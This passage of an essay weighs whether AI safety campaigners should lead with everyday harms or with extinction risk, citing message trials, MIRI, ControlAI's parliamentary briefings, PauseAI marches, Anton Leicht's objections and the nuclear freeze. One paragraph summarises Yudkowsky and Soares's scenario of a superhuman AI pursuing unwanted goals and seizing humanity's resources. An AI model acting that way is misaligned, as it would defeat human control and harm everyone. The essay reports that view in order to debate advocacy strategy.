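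But better explanations help. In that experiment, participants made smaller errors when they saw how long cases took to double instead of a daily growth rate. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people mistook the virus's exponential growth for linear growth, and that correcting the mistake made them more willing to support restrictions. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar result from Germany. These results suggest that campaigners should say "doubles every six months" and show what that means, but they don't show that campaigners should lead with everyday harms instead.

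This bias also isn't a clear reason to lead with everyday harms. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably also underestimate how many jobs it could take. And YouGov's polls suggest that people can fear extinction from AI without understanding how AI could improve itself.

### Dangers outside one's own experience

Trippenbach and colleagues base their third barrier on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when it relates to themselves. They argue that a parent can easily imagine losing a child as Adam Raine's parents did, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. That seems plausible, but the effect is about memory. It doesn't show that people will ignore dangers they haven't experienced, or that experiencing a danger will make them campaign against it.

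Research on frightening messages is better evidence for the same conclusion. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing the audience's vulnerability changed what people intended to do and what they did, even when the messages didn't dwell on how bad the outcome would be. An extinction warning describes the worst possible outcome, but listeners may not feel personally at risk.

But people can worry about things beyond their own lives, as Travis M.'s survey showed. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend targeting two audiences, one of which they call the World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people across five countries. World Guardians tend to be affluent and a little older, and they don't see their own jobs as especially vulnerable to AI. Yet they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 57% are concerned about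 AI making decisions in warfare.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is harder for the theory to explain. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite it as a film that made an issue more salient, although its subject was mass death. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people still remembered the bombing of Europe and Asia in the Second World War.

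This explains why viewers could picture the danger, but if people avoid reminders of death, it doesn't explain why they were willing to watch a film about it. Most American viewers had never lived through an air raid either, and the film showed them a fictional attack on Kansas. A good story may therefore be able to make an unfamiliar catastrophe feel real. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that existing films do this for AI, because killer robots and heroic rescues make a takeover look like fantasy. That may be a reason both to talk about jobs and to describe an AI catastrophe through ordinary people and places.

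### Worry and willingness to act

The technology founder's 2026 essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, builds on this work. It also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*. The founder repeats the points about death and exponential growth but replaces the self-reference effect with the idea that stories need a victim to rescue and a role for the listener. The founder argues that extinction leaves no survivors to root for, so people feel powerless. The founder credits this idea to Trippenbach and colleagues, who don't make it, but it fits the finding that frightening messages work better when people believe they can help.

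The founder's main claim is that the harms people worry about most aren't necessarily the ones they will act on. AI replacing human relationships came first in the Seismic Foundation's survey but scored only 38 out of 100 in the British trial of willingness to act. Environmental damage came first in that trial and extinction came last. Similarly, people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom saw job loss as a reason for political action. The founder concludes that a harm is most likely to mobilise people when it is specific, local, immediate and "fightable".

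The founder also compares two campaigns from early 2026. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to a London march, its largest protest so far. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes most of a day. The petition also opposed a single building, while PauseAI wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. We can't tell whether the petition drew more people because of the harm it addressed, the effort it required or the size of its demand.

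The politics of guns supports the founder's emphasis on action. Trippenbach and colleagues cite gun rights as an issue whose salience campaigners successfully raised, while the founder cites gun control as one on which enormous public pressure achieved little. In the fight between the two, the side with the more persistent organisation has often beaten the side with more public sympathy. So the number of people who keep taking action on AI may matter more than the number of voters who rank it highly.

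The founder accepts that ordinary voters usually have little influence, citing a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions in which their preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. But the founder argues that lobbyists are strongest while an issue is technical and obscure, and weaker once it starts to decide elections. On this view, the public should make AI impossible for politicians to ignore, and experts should draft rules that work. As a warning, the founder cites a recent British AI bill that was well intentioned but used loose, emotive definitions.

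This division of labour only works if both groups want the same thing. People who organised to stop a data centre may not be satisfied with an audit requirement for AI developers, however well experts draft it. The founder proposes keeping campaigners and drafters in constant contact, so that the public demands only what experts think is workable. That would be difficult with hundreds of independent local groups, whose members didn't join to take instructions from AI safety organisations.

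### From everyday harms to catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues use the suicides of chatbot users to show how a narrow harm could lead to broad rules. A government might respond with compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against a catastrophically dangerous model. Or it might require only age limits and parental controls, which would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Even compulsory testing would help only if it covered the right dangers. A test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm wouldn't show whether it could help someone make a virus. But a regulator with the power to block chatbots that encourage self-harm could later be given power over those that could help make a virus.

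Trippenbach and colleagues say this outcome depends on campaigners deliberately connecting each everyday harm to the need for wider regulation. They also warn that companies could dismiss the campaigns as moral panic. The founder says the essay's least proven claim is that the two kinds of rules overlap.

The strategy can also tempt advocates to repeat claims they don't believe. Andy Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, is best known for correcting misconceptions about the environmental impact of data centres. People often ask why Masley doesn't go along with them for the sake of AI safety. Masley thinks the backlash against data centres is a good chance to get more people thinking seriously about AI, but doubts that it will make AI safer on its own. The temptation is strongest with environmental damage, because that was the harm that most increased willingness to act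 in the British trial.

A commenter on the founder's essay agreed with its advice because they consider extinction risk "massively overblown". They would join a movement against harms that are already visible, but not one devoted to extinction risk, partly because they think it would help AI companies with their marketing. Leading with everyday harms could therefore recruit people whom extinction warnings drive away, but those recruits might leave, or feel used, if the movement later turned to extinction. Another reader asked the commenter which harms they meant and what measures they wanted. The alliance depends on the answers, because people who disagree about extinction can campaign together for independent audits but are much less likely to agree on halting the development of superintelligence.

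Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks the two sides have more in common than this suggests. McCoy told Transformer that worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms" of the same problem that extinction campaigners want to solve, which is that a small group of investors and executives is gathering enormous power without accountability. That gives the alliance a shared opponent, though someone who mainly wants to break up that power might accept dangerous AI if it were publicly owned. Sherman's approach is less likely to leave people feeling betrayed later, because Sherman campaigns on everyday harms while saying openly that extinction is the main concern.

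## The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

Unlike Sherman, three organisations begin with the risk of extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for about two decades, now campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, and PauseAI organises protests and volunteer lobbying. All three want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they think the public won't agree to that without hearing what superintelligence might do.

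The best-known version of their warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't choose in detail what those systems end up wanting. A system far more capable than humans would probably want something people don't, and would take the resources it needed from us. No one would survive the first failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

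### A remedy that fits only one danger

People who hear only about lost jobs or lonely teenagers have no reason to support monitoring everyone who owns nine AI chips, because such monitoring makes sense only if the alternative might be everyone's death. MIRI's communications strategy (2024) adds that lawmakers build coalitions through compromise. A retraining program still helps some workers if its budget is halved, but a ban that exempts one developer may prevent nothing. MIRI concluded that lawmakers will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that superhuman AI could kill their own children.

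This argument is weaker for more modest measures. MIRI also asks governments to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI development later. People could support that because they fear cyberattacks or distrust AI companies, without thinking about extinction.

People recruited over other AI harms may also be satisfied by remedies that don't reduce the extinction risk. Suppose a group that fears extinction recruits Maria, a bookkeeper, with a leaflet about AI taking office jobs. She signs a petition, writes to her MP and attends two meetings. The following spring, the government offers £10,000 for retraining to anyone who loses work to AI. Maria takes the money, qualifies as an electrician and stops coming to meetings, since the government has acted on the one problem the group told her about. The minister is happy too, because the fund ended the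 complaints without upsetting any AI company. The companies are still training more powerful systems as fast as before, but when the group asks Maria to support a limit on training, she can't see what it has to do with her.

The group may not have lost much, since Maria might have thrown away a leaflet about extinction. She might also come back angrier if AI started doing electricians' work. But the group's volunteers have spent their time on a retraining fund, and a parliament that thinks it has just dealt with AI may not return to the subject for years.

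One PauseAI organiser tried recruiting people through their concerns about other AI harms and gave up. The organiser had expected these recruits to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. This is one person's experience, and sharing a post is a weak test, but it fits the worry about Maria, because artists who want payment for their work don't necessarily want a pause.

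PauseAI's British branch tries to get some of the benefits of both approaches. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by its lead organiser, describes job automation and autonomous weapons as a "stepping stone" towards confronting extinction, and treats the group's name as a safeguard against watering down its demands. An organiser of PauseAI's independent American branch similarly told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that the branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions. If Maria had joined PauseAI because of her job, she would at least have known that it wasn't asking for a retraining fund.

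### When leading with another harm is dishonest

Advocates of plain speaking also object on moral grounds to campaigners hiding their real reason for wanting a halt. A halt would deprive people of useful technology, and voters can't judge whether that loss is justified unless they know the reason for it. MIRI complained that many people at more diplomatic organisations share its fears in private but present a weaker version in public. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, so candour may lose an organisation some invitations now but will protect its reputation.

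Two advocates argued about this online. The first saw nothing to gain by "hiding under the banner" of moderate harms from today's models, and much to lose if the resulting laws dealt only with those harms. The second objected to the word "hiding", arguing that people worried about either present-day or catastrophic harms can want the same rules, because both kinds of harm raise the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. For example, a law could require the most advanced models to meet a long list of safety criteria before release, as nuclear power plants must. If artists helped pass that law in return for adding copyright protection to the list, the second advocate would call it a partnership.

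They seem to be describing different situations. A useful test is whether the listener would withdraw their support on learning the speaker's main reason. Suppose the group tells Maria that licensing the largest AI models will protect her job, while privately expecting it to do nothing for bookkeepers. That is misleading even if everything the group says about job losses is true, because she is helping to pass a law that won't help her. If a trade union and a group that fears extinction both ask for independent audits and each gives its own reasons, neither misleads anyone. The London march of February 2026 was an open coalition like this. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global chief executive, telling the marchers "We do not agree on everything" before arguing that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

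It is harder to judge an advocate who simply doesn't mention extinction. An advocate with one minute can't list every motive, and leaving something out isn't always deceptive. A doctor who tells a smoker how much money they would save by quitting isn't hiding the risk of cancer, because the smoker already knows about it. In 2024 few voters would have guessed that a campaigner talking about jobs was motivated by fear of extinction. In September 2026 most Americans polled said they were concerned about human survival, so an advocate who starts with jobs now is probably hiding less.

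Honesty also limits what advocates can say about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an honest statement of their view. An advocate who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% would mislead people by repeating it.

### How a strange claim becomes ordinary

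MIRI asks people who worry about extinction to discuss it with friends and family, because many of them have kept quiet for years. Hearing others raise the subject could also help people who, as Elsey and Moss suggested, fear looking silly. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* applies the same idea to politics. It proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and asking them to take a position. A lawmaker who would feel foolish warning about extinction alone may be willing to do so alongside a hundred colleagues.

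The events of September 2026 partly support this. Only two people took part in PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023. On 18 September, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands had joined the campaign within days. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director and one of those two protesters, gave much of the credit to Jacob Coxon's warning. But stories about AI agents hacking companies appeared at the same time, and campaigners had been repeating the warning for three years without this effect. Repetition probably needs a credible insider or a visible incident, preferably both, to work. The earlier campaigning still mattered because it gave alarmed people something to join.

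Some organisations with other priorities now lead with the extinction risk. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which supports a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, opens with top AI scientists' warnings of a greater than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The group is best known for campaigning on food, water and the climate, so it is using the extinction risk to mobilise people who joined over more tangible issues.

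### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The best evidence for plain speaking comes from British lawmakers. ControlAI began contacting them in December 2024 with no connections in Parliament. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes briefing lawmakers "without mincing words", and many had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About half of those who weren't already supporters signed after their meeting.

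These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a community that works with ControlAI and declare a conflict of interest. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. The table compares it with three of those eight and counts only members of the Westminster Parliament.

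| Campaign | Demand | Signatories at Westminster | Time taken | Signatories per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 93 | 16 months | About 70 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | About 45 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

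ControlAI's campaign wasn't the fastest of the four, and only about half of its 93 signatories were elected MPs, whereas the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. But ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, and its cause was unfamiliar. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over 100 staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. The People's Pledge began with 61% of the public on its side.

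The statement is milder than ControlAI's message. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation but doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI speaks plainly in the briefing and then asks for something that a cautious politician can sign. This resembles the gradual approach that MIRI rejects, though it isn't dishonest, since ControlAI's final aim is public.

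Some lawmakers have since gone further. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach. Coxon's warning can't have prompted the legislation, because *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already describing British and American bills on the day Coxon posted it.

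The government's refusal points to a limit of ControlAI's method. The group mostly briefs backbenchers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

The campaign is also weaker evidence about ordinary voters than about politicians. ControlAI's British supporters sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at most one for every thousand emails. Most of the signatures came from briefings, which are long conversations with people who have agreed to listen. According to Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), ControlAI's only staff member in Canada has briefed more than 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each, and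 over 40 parliamentarians there now publicly support its statement. An advocate with one minute of a voter's time can't explain nearly as much.

### Books, videos and marches

Plain warnings have reached a large audience, although advocates paid to reach some of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI (2025) reported that the book had influenced members of Congress but that it wasn't yet clear how much action would follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. By January 2026 more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's website tools to contact British and American lawmakers, a tiny share of the viewers but far more people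 than had ever marched about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues complained that extinction warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation. Until September 2026 this was hard to dispute, and such warnings had also scored poorly in message tests. The protests have grown since September, but only in some places.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Main demand or theme | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | AI company heads should back a pause | Just over 300 |
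| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco | Freeze AI development and regulate it | About two dozen |
| 21 November | London | Pause the most advanced AI | Hundreds, or nearly 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Control AI and the growth of data centres | Hundreds |

The February figure is from a PauseAI press release (2026). The march may overstate the appeal of extinction warnings, because about half of the marchers were with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. For November, CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly 1,000 people, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* mentioned only hundreds. PauseAI called the November rally its largest. If the higher figure is right, turnout more than tripled in nine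 months.

In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters nine days after Coxon's post, in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. San Francisco's October protest had a broader message and drew about as many people. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), it was part of a walkout across 50 cities and campuses, and some of the signs were about water and the power of technology companies.

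Two London marches allow a closer comparison. Two weeks after PauseAI's November march, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led another along the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports hundreds of marchers and a strong focus on data centres' energy use. PauseAI's march, which had the narrower message, was therefore at least comparable in size and may have been larger. The organisers, mailing lists and preparation time all differed, so this doesn't prove that extinction draws bigger crowds, but it is evidence against the idea that a campaign has to lead with everyday harms to get people onto the street.

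PauseAI UK's organiser estimates that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months and imagines a million people marching in Westminster. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years at that rate. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* raised a similar problem with its goal of 10,000 dedicated volunteers. PauseAI UK replies that a serious but survivable AI disaster could bring in millions of people at once. September brought a smaller influx of sign-ups, but at most about one in twenty of those people can have marched in November.

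### The nuclear freeze

A mass movement against annihilation has existed before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists took this "freeze" to town meetings and local ballots. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people marched to Central Park in New York, and that autumn voters approved a freeze measure in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which argued that nuclear war could end the human species, became a bestseller the same year. Evidently many people could face the subject, as did viewers of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, a year later.

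But the campaigners did more than warn that the world could end. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, described what a single bomb would do to its audience's own city. The freeze was also simple enough to explain in a sentence, and it didn't require Americans to disarm first.

The movement's political results were mixed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate blocked a freeze that October. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it. The freeze never happened, but Reagan softened his language about nuclear war and in 1987 signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to these changes.

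In several ways, AI campaigners face a harder task than anti-nuclear campaigners did in 1982. Almost nobody then doubted that nuclear weapons could kill millions, so the argument was mostly about the remedy, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. Many voters also use AI at work, but they had no everyday use for nuclear weapons. Two governments owned nearly all of those weapons, and satellites could count many of the missiles, while AI development is spread across private companies in several countries. PauseAI UK argues that a halt would still be enforceable because so few firms make the necessary chips.

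Time may be the biggest difference. Supporters of the freeze lost the vote in 1983 but still saw a useful treaty four years later, because deterrence held in the meantime. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a campaign that changes a president's mind four years too late will have achieved nothing.

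## The case against building a mass campaign on any AI harm

A mass campaign could also be worse than no campaign. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in September 2025 that safety groups shouldn't organise the public around any AI harm. Leicht wants rules that reduce catastrophic risk and knows that most people favour regulation, but he objects to advocates recruiting those people into a movement and using it to pressure politicians.

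### How a movement drifts

Leicht first argued that warnings about loss of control and misuse had appeared on magazine covers for years without becoming a political cause. He therefore expected organisers to recruit people who already disliked AI for other reasons, such as concern about their jobs, the environment or inequality, or distrust of technology companies.

A mass movement would be hard to steer. Leicht thinks people commit to a movement's specific demands as well as its broad idea, and feel betrayed when the demands change. But AI safety experts keep having to change their demands. A movement founded to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would have nothing left to ask for, because AI has already passed that level. One founded to restrict models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations would also have an outdated demand, because developers can now get better results by letting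 a finished model compute for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether fewer people were dying. A campaign to prevent extinction from AI would have no similar way to check whether last year's law had reduced the risk. Leicht therefore expects members to return to the grievances that led them to join, and the most popular of these to become the campaign's focus.

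He compares such a campaign to the one for Britain to leave the European Union, which united voters with very different motives behind one demand but couldn't transfer them to another cause, and he cites the weakness of the UK Independence Party after the referendum. That example is less convincing now, because the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, later won over many of the same voters with a new party and a different main demand, lower immigration. But a coalition that survives by changing its demands is little help to an advocate who needs one particular law.

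Leicht gave a clearer example in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from summer 2026. If unemployment reached 10%, he would expect voters to demand a halt to the *use* of AI at work, not to its development. Companies could comply by using their best models only in-house, to build better ones. That would satisfy the workers, but Leicht thinks the most frightening scenarios involve those internal models, which someone might steal or the company might lose control of. The same reasoning applies to other members of an imagined coalition.

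| What a member fears | A law that would satisfy them | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Losing their job to AI | Limits on AI agents in the workplace | Companies develop stronger models for internal use |
| A data centre nearby | A ban on building it | The developer builds elsewhere, perhaps abroad |
| Loss of control | Enforced limits on development in every capable country | Much less, if the limits hold |

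The first two laws are far easier to pass than the third. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht applied this argument to a moratorium on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. He expected groups with larger lobbies to settle the details of any such law. He also expected politicians to campaign on an American moratorium in the next presidential primaries and leave the international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, beyond the reach of American voters. Climate campaigners can usually welcome a weak law because any cut in emissions helps, but Leicht thinks a pause in one country could be worse than no pause.

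A critic replied in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* that this requires an oddly exact balance of power, in which extinction campaigners are strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to influence its terms. The critic expected America's national security establishment to oppose a unilateral pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that the critic's prediction was also very specific. Another reader pointed out that the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections. Leicht had already argued that supply chains would shift to avoid such a ban, and the clause might be dropped to get the bill passed.

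### Losing the trust of policymakers

Leicht also thinks a movement could damage the support that safety advocates already have. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht credits opposition from the populist right, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year organising those voters, the moratorium's supporters could have called them astroturf, meaning a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. He argues that politicians care about 5,000 volunteers mainly because they are a sign that many more people feel the same way, and that 5,000 recruited activists would be much weaker evidence of that.

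The experts could lose their standing as well. Research on protest describes a "radical flank effect", in which confrontational activists make moderates seem reasonable by comparison. Leicht accepts this but says it depends on people being able to tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

Some of the incidents he feared have happened. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 after a member of the protest group Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. According to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". It isn't clear that lawmakers hold safety researchers responsible for any of this, and ControlAI has kept its access to British lawmakers while warning them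 about extinction.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of online posts in September 2026 that accused people who warn about AI of astroturfing as part of a paid influence campaign. Johnston attributes much of the wave to industry insiders and political groups but acknowledges that many well-funded organisations do promote warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the argument, was a poor target for the accusation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left Anthropic after four months, before receiving any of the shares that would have let him profit from the company's success.

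Most of the public doesn't seem to have believed the accusation, since few people in that month's Politico poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Politicians may have been more receptive. Johnston says the claims gained ground with several of them and with the White House, the audience Leicht was worried about. But the accusers needed only one resignation and some existing donors to make the charge, so advocates might have faced it even if nobody had tried to build a movement.

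Officials may also be tired of hearing about AI catastrophe. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quotes an October Axios report saying that even officials and lawmakers who support AI wish its founders would stop talking about catastrophe and build safe products. But their complaint was about chief executives, not protesters or researchers.

### What expert advocates would do instead

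Leicht instead proposes a collection of narrow organisations, each speaking for a group it really represents. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Others could represent workers or artists. A group that works on one issue is harder for another cause to take over, and if it makes a mistake, critics can't easily blame AI safety as a whole.

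Leicht proposes that experts work on catastrophic risk in three steps. First, governments would require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can understand what the companies disclose. Second, they would build a closely supervised market of independent auditors. Third, they would write narrow rules for whatever problems the auditors found. He puts the rules last because he doesn't think anyone yet knows enough to write them.

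The reply to Leicht asks what happens if the auditors find that a model is too dangerous to build. Someone would then have to stop its development, and under his plan nobody would have prepared the public for that. Leicht could answer that an auditor's finding would persuade politicians better than a march. But by his own estimate the plan would take "months to years", which is little use to people who think the time for weak measures has already passed.

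Transformer credits expert advocates with the British government's AI Security Institute, the safety testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers report on their models. It also notes that these achievements were fragile. President Trump revoked the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law. Measures like these have few defenders when the government changes because most voters have never heard of them.

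*Seductive Salience* (Leicht, April 2026) argues that some issues should stay out of the headlines for as long as possible. Leicht expects that once AI becomes a major political issue, opinion on it will follow the economy and older grievances, and voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause. He thinks experts from both camps should quietly settle policies that need precision, such as those on catastrophic risk. When public attention is unavoidable or necessary, as with large payments to displaced workers, he thinks they should have workable proposals ready before politicians look for them.

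Leicht admits that keeping the public out troubles him on democratic grounds. He answers that elected officials deserve time to try to solve a problem, and that voters can judge the results at the next presidential election. But voters can't easily judge a policy that experts have deliberately kept quiet. And anyone who expects superintelligence before that election will think the judgement comes too late.

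### When public opinion affects policy

Negotiating quietly makes sense only if the right side tends to win quiet negotiations. To show that voters lack influence, the technology founder cited a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups had wanted. When Gilens and Page considered all three groups together, they estimated influence on a common scale at 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, a figure they couldn't distinguish from zero.

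Average citizens still got much of what they wanted, because they usually agreed with the affluent. Other political scientists reanalysed the data and found that the middle class and the rich took opposite sides on only 185 of the questions, and that the rich won 53% of those. So the study is better evidence that organised groups have influence than that ordinary people have none.

Averages across 1,779 questions also hide the difference between prominent issues and obscure ones. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. When an issue became prominent, politicians had to think about voters, and the managers'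 advantages counted for less. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found a similar pattern in American states. Across 39 policies, state law matched majority opinion only about half the time, but it followed opinion more closely on issues that received more attention.

Movement-builders can fairly take this as support, since AI companies have the expertise and access that Culpepper describes. But these studies measure whether governments do what people want, not whether the resulting laws work. They therefore don't contradict Leicht, who doubts that a loud public would get the right law passed, not that it could get a law passed at all. Gilens and Page also found that when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. This fits Leicht's observation that the anti-AI coalition is good at blocking proposals, as it did with the moratorium, but divided over what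 to ask for.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes how the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, but Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws, one of the industry's main priorities. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. That majority lost because hardly anyone at the time was choosing a candidate based on AI.

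### The replies from movement-builders

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, thinks AI needs a movement. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, it listed five things a movement depends on: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It thought grievances about AI were still scattered and no trigger event had happened yet. It also argued that trigger events strengthen existing movements more than they create new ones, so waiting for a disaster before organising would waste the opportunity.

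Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, told Transformer that climate campaigners benefited from using many tactics at once, from school strikes to shareholder votes. She cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, as a useful radical flank. The public disliked the protests and Insulate Britain itself said they had failed, but Social Change Lab credits them with making home insulation a much more prominent issue and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. It is hard to know how much those groups would have won without the protests.

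Rogers says variety works for climate campaigners because they agree on one goal, limiting global warming, and wonders whether people worried about AI could agree on one. Leicht sees no sign of it. He points out that when Sanders proposed the data centre moratorium, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea rather than offering a gentler version, so the radicals had no moderates to help. This example covers only one bill in one week of March. Insulate Britain's demand was unusually easy to moderate, since a government can insulate fewer houses.

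Industry spending gives campaigners another reason not to rely on experts. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on climate policy, says the climate movement learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative.

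Leicht thinks the comparison with tobacco or oil is wrong because AI safety has money, good policy ideas and connections in Washington. He also warns AI companies that if they refuse to compromise, advocates will turn to the public and the companies will end up with worse rules. That warning is credible only if advocates might be able to rouse the public, so the quiet negotiators he favors benefit from the campaigners he wants funders to abandon.

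### After AI became a mass issue

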